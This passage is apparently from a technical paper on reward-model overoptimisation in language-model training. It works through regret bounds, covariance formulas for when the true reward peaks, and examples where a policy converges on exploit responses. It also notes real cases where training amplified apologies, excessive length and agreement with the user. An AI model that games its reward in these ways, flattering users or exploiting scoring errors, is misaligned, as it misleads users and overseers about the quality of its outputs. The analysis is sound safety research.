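*On the Linear convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Algorithm* (Khodadadian, Jhunjhunwala and colleagues, 2021) proves that the error eventually shrinks by a constant factor per round, which is faster than 1/T. *Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) cites a later result that this factor is exp(−ηΔ), where Δ is the lead of the best option over the next best. For the loop, this agrees with the earlier limit of exp(−λΔ)/π_0(S) on the share of lower-scoring responses. But reward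 models produce finely graded scores, so the lead may be tiny. If the top response starts at a probability of one in a million and leads by 0.001, that limit is uninformative until the total tilt passes 13,800. Until then, the 1/T bound is more useful.

### How far practical training is from the theorem

A language model's responses share billions of parameters rather than having one each, so raising the probability of one response changes the probabilities of others. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* shows that the natural gradient then finds the parameter change that best reproduces the advantages in the least-squares sense, so the update is only as close to a tilt as the network allows. Computing this change directly is impractical because the Fisher matrix for a model with 7 billion parameters would have about 5 × 10^19 entries.

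Common algorithms use approximations that take less computation. TRPO limits the KL divergence of each update, and for small steps it stays close to the natural policy gradient. PPO instead limits changes in probability by clipping them. *Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) reviews the links between these algorithms and exponential weights. These links help explain the algorithms, but they don't mean the regret bound holds for a particular training run.

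The difference can be large in the Kimi training method, which approximates log Z. Suppose responses either pass or fail, 10% of them pass at the start of a round, and η = 10. The exact tilt leaves failing responses with 0.04% of the probability, while the formula that Xu and colleagues derive for the Kimi update leaves them with about 25%. They argue that this smaller change is an advantage when each prompt has only a few samples. But a developer who assumed the exact tilt would greatly overestimate how far one round had moved the policy.

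Sampling causes a more basic problem, since a batch may miss rare responses. With 1,000 samples per round, a response with probability one in a million has about a 0.1% chance of appearing in a given round. *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* gives a bound for learners that see only the reward of the option they chose. For n options, this bound is 2√n times the bound for learners that see every option's reward, which makes it too large to be useful for the number of responses a language model can write. A network can do better by generalising from similar responses, but the theorem does not quantify the improvement.

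Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* that this failure can happen even when every round draws new samples from the latest policy. They study a method that imitates mirror descent and learns from comparisons between responses, with an anchor penalty of strength β. In the case they construct, the number of samples needed grows exponentially in 1/β. With β = 0.01, the method has at least a 95% chance of making no useful progress in the first 900 million samples.

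The theorem also assumes that each round reaches its target. Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026) show in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* that a partial step toward a better policy can lower the average reward. For example, three responses might have rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. The student gives them probabilities of 10%, 60% and 30%, and the teacher gives them 45%, 2% and 53%. The teacher's average reward is 0.46 and the student's is 0.40. A small natural-gradient step that reduces KL(student ‖ teacher) lowers the student's average because most of the probability it takes from the middle response goes to the worst one.

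In iterated distillation, a small step toward the teacher raises the average proxy reward when the teacher is an exact tilt of the student. In Agrawal and colleagues' formula, the change in average reward depends on the covariance between the reward and log[π_teacher(y)/π_student(y)]. For a tilt, that logarithm is η r̂(y) plus a constant, so the covariance is η times the variance of the proxy reward, which is never negative. The increase isn't guaranteed if the target is estimated from a few samples or the teacher is formed in some other way.

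### What follows for the true reward

None of these proofs involves r*. The comparison policy q can be any policy, including one that always gives the response with the largest scoring error. If the top-scoring response is an exploit, meaning a response that scores high without the quality the score is meant to measure, the fixed-reward theorem gives the rate at which the loop converges to it.

Suppose the exploit has a score of 1, a true reward of 0 and a starting probability of one in a million, while every other response scores at most 0.9. The theorem guarantees an average proxy reward of at least 1 − 13.8/λ. This is possible only if the exploit's probability is at least 1 − 138/λ, which is 50% at a total tilt of 276 and 90% at 1,382. The actual probability can be higher. If all the other responses score exactly 0.9, the exploit already reaches 50% at a total tilt of 138. Rarity gives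 little protection, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the starting probability. An exploit a thousand times rarer needs only 50% more tilt. A run that converges on the exploit has low regret because regret is measured on the proxy reward, even though the exploit's true reward is 0.

To say anything about the true reward, one needs an assumption about the size of the proxy's errors. The simplest is that |r̂(y) − r*(y)| ≤ ε for every response y. Replacing r* with r̂ then changes the average reward of any policy by at most ε. Doing this once for q and once for π_T gives

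E_q[r*] − E_{π_T}[r*] ≤ 2ε + KL(q ‖ π_0)/(ηT).

More training shrinks the second term but not the first, and the 2ε can't be made smaller in general. Let ε = 0.1, and suppose that one response has a true reward of 0.70 but a score of 0.60, while a worse one has a true reward of 0.51 but a score of 0.61. The loop converges to the worse response and loses 0.19 in true reward, almost the full 2ε.

Under this assumption, overoptimisation would be limited. Exact tilting never lowers the average proxy reward, so the final policy's proxy reward is at least as high as that of any earlier policy π_t. Its true reward can therefore be at most 2ε lower than that of π_t, no matter how long training continues. With an error of at most 0.01 everywhere, a developer would lose at most 0.02 compared with stopping at the best moment.

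The assumption can hold when a program checks the answer exactly. If the only goal is a valid proof of a stated theorem and the proof checker is correct, then ε is zero and the regret bound applies to the true reward. The assumption is much less plausible for a learned reward model, because the limit has to hold for every string the language model could write, including strings unlike anything the labellers compared. Training reduces the reward model's average error on a sample of responses, but one badly overrated string outside that sample is enough to break the assumption.

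Average error is a poor measure of how wrong the reward model is on such strings. Suppose the model is exactly right except on one in a million responses from π_0, which it scores too high by 1. Its average error under π_0 is 0.000001, and a validation set of 10,000 responses has a 1% chance of containing one it gets wrong. But ε is 1, so the bound guarantees nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

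Aminian and colleagues use a measure of error that lies between these extremes:

(1/λ) log E_{π_0}[exp(λ (r* − r̂)²)].

At λ = 0 it is the mean squared error under π_0, and as λ grows it approaches the square of the largest error. For the reward model just described, it is about 0.000002 at a total tilt of 1, 0.05 at 13.8 and 0.72 at 50. It increases because the reward model's rare errors count for more as the policy tilts further.

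## The point at which more tilting lowers the true reward

The true reward can rise for many rounds and then fall, even as the proxy reward keeps increasing toward its maximum. An exact formula gives the slope of the true reward at any total tilt, however large the proxy's errors are.

### The slope of the true reward

Write E_λ[r*] for the average true reward at total tilt λ. By the unrolled formula,

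E_λ[r*] = Σ π_0(y) r*(y) exp(λ r̂(y)) / Σ π_0(y) exp(λ r̂(y)).

Differentiating with respect to λ multiplies each term of the numerator and the denominator by r̂(y). The quotient rule then gives

d E_λ[r*]/dλ = E_λ[r* r̂] − E_λ[r*] E_λ[r̂] = Cov_λ(r*, r̂).

The rate at which further tilting changes the expected true reward is the covariance between the reward model's score and the true reward under the current policy. This covariance is positive when responses that score above the current average also tend to be better than average, and a small further tilt then improves the model. The turning point is where the covariance crosses zero from above, because a further tilt makes the model worse once the covariance is negative.

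*Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) derives the same identity for a tilt over inputs instead of responses. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) locates the peak for a softened form of best-of-N by finding where a covariance is zero. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) also proves that the proxy reward never falls as the tilt grows, so a developer can't find the turning point by waiting for the proxy reward to drop.

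The covariance is also a sum over pairs of responses:

Cov_λ(r*, r̂) = Σ π_λ(y) π_λ(y′) [r*(y) − r*(y′)] [r̂(y) − r̂(y′)],

with each pair counted once. A pair that the proxy ranks correctly adds to the slope, and a misranked pair subtracts from it. Each pair counts in proportion to the product of its two current probabilities, and tilting changes those probabilities. Misranked pairs that hardly matter at the start can dominate later.

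If the proxy never scores a worse output above a better one, more tilting never lowers the true reward, however inaccurate the scores are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the simplest case, a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward.

This protection applies only to the tilted path. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two rewards hackable if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. It proves that when every stochastic policy is allowed, two rewards are hackable unless one is constant or both rank all policies identically. Suppose three responses have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 10. The proxy ranks every pair correctly, so tilting doesn't lower the true reward. But an optimiser that doesn't follow the tilted path could move from always giving the middle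 response, which gives a reward of 1 on both measures, to giving the worst response 60% of the time and the best one 40% of the time. This would raise the proxy reward to 4 and lower the true reward to 0.8.

The formula holds separately for each prompt, because the tilt renormalises within each prompt. Over a set of prompts, the slope is the average of the within-prompt covariances. A correlation computed on responses pooled from many prompts also reflects differences between prompts. Easy prompts tend to get both higher scores and better answers, which raises the pooled correlation, but training can't replace hard prompts with easy ones. The pooled correlation can therefore be strongly positive while the average within-prompt covariance is negative.

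In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found positive correlations between proxy and true rewards even where agents were exploiting the proxy. They trained agents on nine faulty proxies in simulations of traffic, epidemic policy and blood-glucose control, and in an Atari game. In five cases, more capable agents earned less true reward. Yet over 30 episodes from a single policy, the two rewards usually had a strong positive correlation, which was lower late in training but still high. Some of this correlation may have come from random variation in the simulations. Light traffic, for example, would raise both rewards whatever the agent did.

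### A worked example

Suppose a model gives three kinds of response to a prompt:

- An ordinary response has a starting probability of 0.9, a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 0.
- A good response has a starting probability of 0.0999, a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1.
- An exploit has a starting probability of 0.0001, a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of −1.

The exact tilt gives these figures:

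| Total tilt λ | Ordinary | Good | Exploit | Proxy reward | True reward | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.01% | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.995 |
| 2 | 54.8% | 44.9% | 0.3% | 0.456 | 0.446 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 13.5% | 82.0% | 4.5% | 0.910 | 0.775 | 0.12 |
| 4.14 | 11.9% | 82.9% | 5.2% | 0.933 | 0.777 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 5.0% | 82.7% | 12.3% | 1.073 | 0.704 | −0.63 |
| 6 | 1.6% | 70.1% | 28.3% | 1.268 | 0.418 | −0.92 |
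| 8 | 0.1% | 25.1% | 74.8% | 1.748 | −0.498 | −0.996 |

The true reward peaks at 0.777 and then falls much faster than it rose. By a total tilt of about 6.7, it has lost the whole gain. The proxy reward rises throughout, and its curve shows no sign of the peak in the true reward.

The proxy ranks the ordinary–good pair correctly and misranks the other two. At the start, the correct pair contributes 0.9 × 0.0999, or about 0.090, to the covariance, and the two misranked pairs together subtract only 0.0002. At the turning point, the correct pair's contribution has risen only to 0.099, and the misranked pairs also subtract 0.099, about 500 times as much as at the start. Most of that subtraction comes from the good–exploit pair, because the good response has become the most common one and further tilting replaces good responses with exploits.

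The substitution x = exp(λ) gives the turning point exactly. After dividing out positive factors, the slope has the sign of

0.08991 − 0.00018x − 0.00001998x²,

which is zero at only one positive value, x = 62.7, or λ = 4.14. If the exploit started out a hundred times rarer, the turning point would move only to 6.5.

The correlation in the last column falls from almost 1 to almost -1, although neither reward function has changed. A developer who measured it on the starting model would probably get a figure even higher than 0.995, because a sample of 1,000 responses has a 90% chance of containing no exploits, in which case the proxy and the true reward agree on every response. A high correlation at the start shows that the first small steps will help, but not at what point further steps stop helping.

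Samples from the starting model do contain information about later tilts, but it is hard to extract. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) proves that the whole change in true reward equals a covariance under the starting model:

E_λ[r*] − E_0[r*] = Cov_0(r*, ω), where ω(y) = π_λ(y)/π_0(y).

The true reward is now paired with the density ratio ω instead of the proxy score. At λ = 8, this ratio is about 2.5 for a good response and 7,484 for an exploit, so the forecast depends almost entirely on how many exploits the sample contains. A sample of 10,000 responses contains one exploit on average and none about 37% of the time.

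The gap between the proxy and the true reward can widen while both are rising, so a widening gap is also an unreliable sign that tilting has gone too far. Gaikwad shows that the gap widens whenever the covariance between r̂ − r* and r̂ is positive. In the example, it grows from 0.01 at λ = 2 to 0.13 at λ = 4, while the true reward rises from 0.446 to 0.775. A developer who stopped when the gap began to widen would give up most of the available gain.

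The step size determines which points on this curve the developer can choose from. With η = 0.5, the true reward is 0.741 after seven rounds, 0.775 after eight and 0.764 after nine. A developer who measures the true reward after every round can go back to the eighth model, which is only 0.002 below the peak. With η = 4, the first round also reaches 0.775, but the second drops to −0.498. The first result is good only because the peak happens to lie near a total tilt of 4. With η = 3, the first two rounds give 0.667 and 0.418, so even the better model is 0.11 below the peak.

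### When there is only one turning point

The curve in the example rises once and falls once. If every curve did this, a developer could stop at the first decline, certain that more tilting would not lead to a higher true reward. Khalaf and colleagues offer a theorem of this kind and base a tuning method called HedgeTune on it.

The theorem covers any family of distributions over proxy scores indexed by a strength θ, such as the total tilt or the N in best-of-N, that meets two conditions. First, raising θ must increase the odds of any higher score against any lower one. Second, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to θ must increase with the score. The exponential tilt meets the first because every round raises those odds, and the second because the derivative at score s is s − E_λ[r̂], which increases with s. The true reward only has to be bounded, since a constant can then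 be added to make it non-negative. Under these conditions, the average true reward is either monotonic in θ or has exactly one peak or trough.

That leaves four regimes:

| Regime | Average true reward as optimisation grows |
|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises throughout |
| Reward hacking | Rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls throughout |

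The theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but the true reward rises and then falls only in the second regime. Reversing the sign of every true reward in the three-response example gives a case of grokking. The average true reward falls to −0.777 at a total tilt of 4.14 and then climbs toward 1, so a developer who stopped at the first decline would miss all of the improvement.

Khalaf and colleagues determine the regime from the slope of the true reward at the lowest and highest proxy scores. They predict reward hacking if the true reward rises with the proxy score at the low end and falls at the high end. The low-end test would suit a path that began with all its probability on the lowest scores, but a training run begins at π_0, which may already be past the point where the true reward peaks.

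Wahi's numerical illustration contains such a case. It has five outputs, with starting probabilities of 50%, 30%, 16%, 3.5% and 0.5%, and compares two proxies. The first proxy overrates the two rarest outputs. Under it, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to 0.67 near a total tilt of 6, then falls to 0.40 at 20. The second proxy gives its highest score to the most common output, whose true reward is 0, and the average true reward falls from the start. This happens even though the true rewards, ordered from the lowest proxy score to the highest, are 0.1, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 and 0, which rise before they fall. The covariance between the second proxy and the true reward under the starting policy is −0.03, which correctly indicates the initial fall.

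The pair formula shows whether the true reward rises or falls at very large tilts. Almost all the probability is then on the highest score, and most of the remainder is on the next one down. More tilting therefore lowers the true reward if the highest-scoring responses have lower true reward on average than those one level below, and raises it if they have higher.

The theorem's main claim also fails as printed. Let the proxy reward take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, with starting weights of 1, 10^−3, 10^−9 and 10^−18 before normalising, and let the true rewards be 0, 1, 0 and 1. These rewards are bounded and non-negative, and the tilt meets both conditions on the family. But each level dominates in turn as the tilt grows:

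| Total tilt λ | Most common proxy level | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 10.4 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 17.3 | 2 | 0.06 |
| 27.6 | 3 | 0.999 |

The true reward rises, falls and rises again, so it has two extrema.

The proof by Khalaf and colleagues misapplies a theorem by Samuel Karlin. *The EM Algorithm is Adaptively-Optimal for Unbalanced Symmetric Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) states the theorem plainly. If a fixed function of the score changes sign n times, then its average under a suitable family of distributions with parameter θ changes sign at most n times as θ varies. Khalaf and colleagues apply this to the true reward multiplied by s − E_λ[r̂]. That product changes sign only once in s, but E_λ[r̂] increases with λ, so the product is a different function at every tilt and the theorem does not apply.

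The theorem's conclusion holds under an extra condition on the true reward. A tilt multiplies the probabilities of all responses with the same score by the same factor, so their relative probabilities never change, as *Steered Not Stirred* points out. Let the calibration curve m(s) be the average true reward of the starting policy's responses with score s. This curve and the starting distribution of scores determine the average true reward at every tilt. The extra condition is that the calibration curve changes direction at most once.

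The proof is short when the scores are whole numbers from 0 upward. Write w_s for the starting probability of score s, and again let x = exp(λ). The average true reward equals some constant c exactly when

Σ w_s (m(s) − c) x^s = 0.

The left side is a polynomial in x, so by Descartes' rule of signs it has at most as many positive roots as there are sign changes in its coefficients, ordered by power. The average true reward therefore crosses c at most as often as the calibration curve does.

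If the calibration curve rises and then falls, it can go from below a constant c to above it and back below, but never from above to below and back above. The same is true of the average true reward. When x is near 0, the average is on the same side of c as the curve's value at the lowest score, and when x is very large, it is on the same side as the curve's value at the highest score. Going from above c to below and back above would therefore take more crossings than Descartes' rule allows. If the average fell and then rose, it would do this for any c slightly above the trough, so it can't rise again after it has fallen. With the signs reversed, the same argument shows that if the calibration curve falls and then rises, the average can't fall again after it has risen.

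The condition has to limit changes of direction in the true reward, because counting crossings alone is not enough. On the four levels above, true rewards of 2, 3, 0 and 1 cross every constant at most twice. But as tilting increases, the average starts at 2.0, rises to about 2.9, drops to about 0.1 and then climbs back toward 1.

For best-of-N, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a more general result in *Whether or Where?*, using a version of the same rule. They define the calibration curve by a response's rank instead of its score, and show that the true reward has no more turning points in N than this curve and can have fewer. With other ways of selecting responses, a single-peaked calibration curve may not be enough to ensure that the true reward has at most one peak. *On Preserving or Reversing Higher-Order Unimodality and Convexity by Sign-Regular Kernels* (2025) proves that a transformation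 which always preserves a single peak must satisfy a stronger version of Khalaf and colleagues' first condition, comparing three scores at a time instead of two. The exponential tilt satisfies the corresponding condition for any number of scores.

### Stopping at the first peak

When the calibration curve has a single peak, once more tilting lowers the true reward, further tilting won't raise it again. Gui and colleagues prove this for best-of-N, where the best N is the first one at which adding another sample doesn't improve the true reward. The corrected theorem gives the same rule for the exponential tilt, provided the developer can measure the true reward accurately enough to tell a decline from noise.

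Without that condition, the first peak may be a poor place to stop. With the same four proxy levels and weights, but true rewards of 0, 0.3, 0 and 1, the average true reward first peaks at about 0.28, then falls, and eventually rises close to 1. A reward model could produce this pattern by overrating a common kind of mediocre answer while still giving its highest scores to excellent ones. A developer who saw only the first decline couldn't distinguish this case from one in which the true reward never recovers.

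Gui and colleagues note that averaging over prompts can also create extra turning points, even if each prompt's curve is well behaved. Suppose half the prompts follow the three-response example. On the other half, the model almost always gives a response with both rewards equal to 0, and one time in a million it gives a response with both rewards equal to 1. The true reward on those prompts always rises with the tilt, but not noticeably until the total tilt passes 10. The average over all prompts climbs to 0.39 near a tilt of 4.1, falls to −0.46 near 10.7 and recovers to about 0. The loop applies one total tilt to every prompt, so it can't stop early on the first half and continue on the second. Plotting separate curves for groups of similar prompts would at least reveal the conflict.

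A run can be unsafe even while the true reward is still rising. Gui and colleagues prove that for any best-of-N curve measured up to some largest N, another curve exists that is almost identical over that range but later returns to the average of unselected responses. This is possible because responses in the top fraction δ of scores have little effect until N approaches 1/δ. Under tilting, too, a rare exploit can have little effect until the total tilt is large. If the exploit in the three-response example started with a probability of one in 100 million instead of one in 10,000, the true reward at a total tilt of 8 would be 0.996 and still rising. It would peak at a tilt of about 8.8 and drop below zero at about 16.

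Gui and colleagues also looked for declines with learned reward models. They combined 13 of these models with five tasks that have checkable answers and took the highest-scoring of N responses, for N up to 32. In six of the 65 combinations, all in code generation, the top-scoring eighth of responses was correct less often than the average response. In one of these six, with the reward model Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at N = 2 and had fallen by 5.9 percentage points at N = 32. In three others, every increase in N lowered accuracy or left it unchanged, and the total losses ranged from 7.6 to 17.1 points.

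Measuring the covariance between correctness and reward rank on the starting model would separate these two patterns. Under Gui and colleagues' formula, the gain from N = 1 to N = 2 is twice this covariance, with rank running from 0 to 1. The covariance is positive for Eurus-RM-7B and zero or negative for the other three reward models, so this check would identify those three before any selection or training but would not detect the decline with Eurus-RM-7B.

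## Which errors in the reward model grow

Two reward models whose errors have the same average size on the starting policy's responses can still lead to opposite results, depending on which responses they misjudge and how fast tilting makes those responses common. The error on response y is e(y) = r̂(y) − r*(y), which is positive when the reward model overrates y.

### When a rare exploit overtakes a good response

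Suppose a good response and an exploit start with probabilities p_good and p_bad, and the exploit scores higher by a gap g. A total tilt of λ multiplies the odds of the exploit against the good response by exp(λg), so the two become equally likely when

λ = log(p_good/p_bad) / g.

In the three-response example, the good response starts out 999 times as common as the exploit and the gap is 1, so the exploit overtakes it at a total tilt of 6.9. The true reward starts to fall well before that, at a tilt of 4.14.

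If the good response is truly better by D, the gap is g = e(bad) − e(good) − D. When e(bad) − e(good) is less than D, the reward model still ranks the pair correctly, and repeated tilting never raises the worse response's probability relative to the better one's.

As in the regret bound, rarity enters only through a logarithm, but the whole expression is divided by the gap in scores. An exploit that is 1,000 times rarer than the good response and scores 0.5 points higher overtakes it at a total tilt of 13.8. One that is 100 million times rarer but scores 3 points higher overtakes it at 6.1. A developer who looked for the reward model's most frequent errors would find the first exploit and miss the second, which overtakes the good response at a lower tilt.

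Some traits that the reward model overrates are common from the start. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy produced more and more of these responses until training collapsed. Wang and colleagues list excessive length and agreement with the user among the traits that training typically amplifies. If responses with such a trait are only ten times rarer than good ones and score 1 point higher, they overtake the good ones at a total tilt of 2.3.

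### Errors unrelated to quality

To see what tilting does to errors in general, group the responses by their true reward v. If p_0(v) is the starting share of a group, its share at total tilt λ is proportional to

p_0(v) × exp(λv) × M_λ(v),

where M_λ(v) is the average of exp(λe) over the starting policy's responses with true reward v. A perfect reward model has M_λ(v) = 1 everywhere. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) derives an extra factor of this kind and notes that it depends on how the spurious part of the reward varies among responses of equal quality.

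If the error is independent of the true reward, M_λ(v) is the same for every group and cancels when the shares are renormalised. The average true reward at each total tilt is then the same as with a perfect reward model. Its slope is the variance of the true reward, which is never negative, so the average never starts to fall as the tilt increases. The error only makes the policy move further from π_0 for the same improvement.

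The normal distribution gives exact figures. Let the true reward have variance σ_r² under π_0, and let the error be independent of it with variance σ_e². At total tilt λ, the true reward has risen by λσ_r² and the average error by λσ_e². The real share of the apparent gain is therefore

σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ_e²),

and it stays the same however far the tilting goes. When the two variances are equal, half the gain is real. Such a reward model ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, which happens to be the rate at which the reward model of Dong and colleagues agreed with its noisy labels.

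Correlation between the error and the true reward changes the share but doesn't necessarily create a turning point. If their covariance is c, the share is (σ_r² + c)/(σ_r² + σ_e² + 2c). Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove this in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* for a developer who keeps only responses above a rising score threshold, and tilting gives the same fraction. They assume that the error varies less than the true reward, which makes the share positive. Without that assumption, c can be below −σ_r², and then every tilt lowers the true reward.

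Majka and El-Mhamdi also find that the correlation between score and quality among the kept responses falls to zero as the threshold rises, even though the true reward of those responses keeps improving. The correlation falls because the kept responses all have nearly the same score. By contrast, exact tilting of a normal distribution leaves the correlation unchanged.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The normal distribution has a light tail, meaning extreme values are very rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than exp(−tx) for every t > 0. If scores under π_0 are heavy-tailed, the average of exp(λr̂) is infinite for every positive λ, so the exact tilt can't be normalised and doesn't exist.

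Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a KL penalty gives little protection in this case. For any target proxy reward and any limit on KL divergence above zero, some policy reaches the target within the limit. The theorem assumes that the average proxy reward under π_0 is finite and that the proxy reward depends only on the finished text. It doesn't assume that error and quality are independent.

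The proof works by slightly raising the combined probability of all responses that score above a high threshold t. Suppose a response scores above t with probability 1/t³. With t = 10,000, raising that probability from one in a trillion to one in 1,000 adds about 15 to the average score and increases the KL divergence by 0.02 nats. With t = 1,000,000, raising the probability to one in 100,000 adds the same 15 but increases the KL divergence by only 0.0003 nats.

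If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to π_0 can't be noticeably better than π_0, so almost all of the gain is error. Kwa and colleagues name this result after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. They prove that such policies exist but don't expect ordinary training to produce them. However, they reach a similar conclusion about keeping only responses that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true reward of the kept responses returns to its starting value as the threshold rises.

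In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form in which large errors go with low quality. In their example, the true reward falls to its minimum as the threshold rises, and it falls faster when the tail is lighter, because a large error is then a more reliable sign of low quality.

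A bounded reward model rules out the extreme result. If scores span a range B, an inequality that Aminian and colleagues also use limits any policy's gain in average score to B√(KL/2). With a range of 1, the 0.02 nats above could raise the average score by at most 0.1. Strictly speaking, every language model with a length limit has bounded scores, since it can write only finitely many responses. Kwa and colleagues therefore call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches large values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well.

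Even with bounded scores, an exploit can win at a large total tilt if it scores highest. Clipping can prevent this if the developer caps scores at or below the good response's score. The good response and the exploit then tie, and tied responses keep their original proportions. However, the clipped scores no longer distinguish good responses from excellent ones. Kwa and colleagues point out another drawback when the true reward is itself heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent with clipped rewards would have no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

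They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with two open models and 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with one of them, Starling 7B-alpha. The scores on the Llama responses looked approximately normal. An adversarial search for high-scoring text found a sequence that scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. Giving that sequence 1% of the probability would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02.

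These results make unlimited gains at negligible KL unlikely for the models tested. They provide much less evidence about rare exploits, which need only a modest advantage in score to grow and would probably be missing from a sample of 16,000 responses.

### Errors tied to quality

Reward model errors that are light-tailed and independent of quality should never cause overoptimisation, but earlier experiments found overoptimisation in language models. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because the errors are not independent of quality.

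The dependence can be subtle. Suppose half the responses have a true reward of 1 and the reward model scores them exactly. The other half have a true reward of 0, and their scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The reward model is unbiased at both levels of quality. But M_λ is exp(λ²/2) for the poor responses and 1 for the good ones, so the average true reward is

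exp(λ) / [exp(λ) + exp(λ²/2)].

It rises from 0.50 to 0.62 at a total tilt of 1, returns to 0.50 at 2 and falls to 0.02 at 4. The overrated poor responses gain far more weight than the underrated ones lose. So removing a reward model's average bias is not enough if its scores are less reliable for bad responses than for good ones.

Kwa and colleagues give a similar case, in which the true reward is normally distributed and scores are noisy only for responses whose true reward is between −1 and 1. As the score threshold rises, the average true reward of the responses that pass it approaches 1, the top of that range, because better responses need less noise to pass. The paper gives the limit as 0, but its point stands, since a perfect reward model would have raised the true reward without limit.

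The position of an error on the scale matters too. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, assume that the true reward is uniform between 0 and 1 under π_0 and that the proxy only rearranges it, so the scores have the same distribution. Every such proxy moves the policy equally far in KL at a given tilt. The average true reward is

λ/(exp(λ) − 1) × ∫ q(u) exp(λu) du,

where u runs from 0 to 1 and q(u) is the true reward of responses with score u. The factor exp(λu) makes mistakes at high scores count most. The formula gives these values for three proxies:

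| Total tilt λ | KL (nats) | Perfect proxy | Top half in reverse order | Bottom 90% in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.807 | 0.632 | 0.493 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 0.900 | 0.595 | 0.642 |
| 50 | 2.91 | 0.980 | 0.520 | 0.974 |

The last proxy misranks most pairs of responses and briefly makes the policy worse, but its final result is close to the perfect proxy's because it ranks the top tenth of responses correctly. The proxy with errors in the top half does better at first, then loses nearly all its gains. That proxy is the better choice for a developer who plans only a small total tilt.

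The model leaves out an important kind of error, the typical exploit in which one bad response scores far above others that are just as bad. This can't happen in the model because the score depends only on true quality, so equally bad responses get the same score.

Zhang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B-Base on rewards from rubrics, which are lists of criteria that another model checks. Rubrics refined by comparing two responses from a weaker model gave a 33.5% win rate against Qwen3-8B on general prompts. Comparing two responses from a stronger model raised this to 36.8%, and using four varied pairs of strong responses raised it to 39.7%. These results fit the theory, but they measure agreement with GPT-4.1, which both wrote the rubrics and judged the outputs.

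### What a small average error guarantees

Developers can estimate a reward model's mean squared error on samples from π_0. To find what this implies for another policy π, let ω(y) = π(y)/π_0(y) be the density ratio. Then E_π|e| = E_{π_0}[ω|e|], and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

E_π|e| ≤ √(E_{π_0}[ω²] × E_{π_0}[e²]).

The average of ω² equals 1 + χ²(π ‖ π_0), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far a policy has moved. So

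E_π|e| ≤ √((1 + χ²(π ‖ π_0)) × E_{π_0}[e²]).

The factor 1 + χ² is often called the coverage coefficient. It is 1 when π is the starting policy π_0 and grows as π concentrates on responses that π_0 rarely produces.

In the three-response example, the reward model's only error is 3, on the exploit, so the root-mean-square error under π_0 is 0.03. At a total tilt of 2, the bound on the average error is 0.047 and the actual average is 0.010. At 4, the bound is 0.155 and the actual average is 0.134. At 8, both are 2.25 to two decimal places. The bound becomes tight because tilting concentrates the policy on the exploit.

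For an exponential tilt, Aminian and colleagues show that the coefficient is Z(2λ)/Z(λ)² and that it rises with λ. With normally distributed scores of variance σ², this is exp(λ²σ²). The KL divergence is λ²σ²/2, so

1 + χ² = exp(2 KL), and E_π|e| ≤ exp(KL) × √(E_{π_0}[e²]).

The guarantee weakens exponentially with distance from the starting policy. If the root-mean-square error is 0.01, the bound reaches 1 at 4.6 nats. Cutting that error tenfold adds only 2.3 nats to that distance. A small average error therefore gives a useful bound only for policies near the starting one.

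Best-of-N spreads its weight more evenly. It never multiplies a response's probability by more than N, and its coefficient is N²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. For N = 1,024, the coefficient is about 512 and the KL divergence from π_0 is 5.93 nats. A tilt of normally distributed scores with the same KL divergence has a coefficient of about 140,000.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that no algorithm that chooses responses using the proxy reward can avoid this problem in general. For any such algorithm, and any coefficient C of at least 16 that some policy attains, there is a problem instance where the algorithm's true reward falls short of that of a comparison policy with coefficient at most C. The shortfall is at least a quarter of √C times the root-mean-square error. Best-of-N can do even worse, with a shortfall that grows roughly as √N.

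A high correlation between proxy and true reward under π_0 gives a similarly local guarantee. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove that, with both gains measured in standard deviations under π_0,

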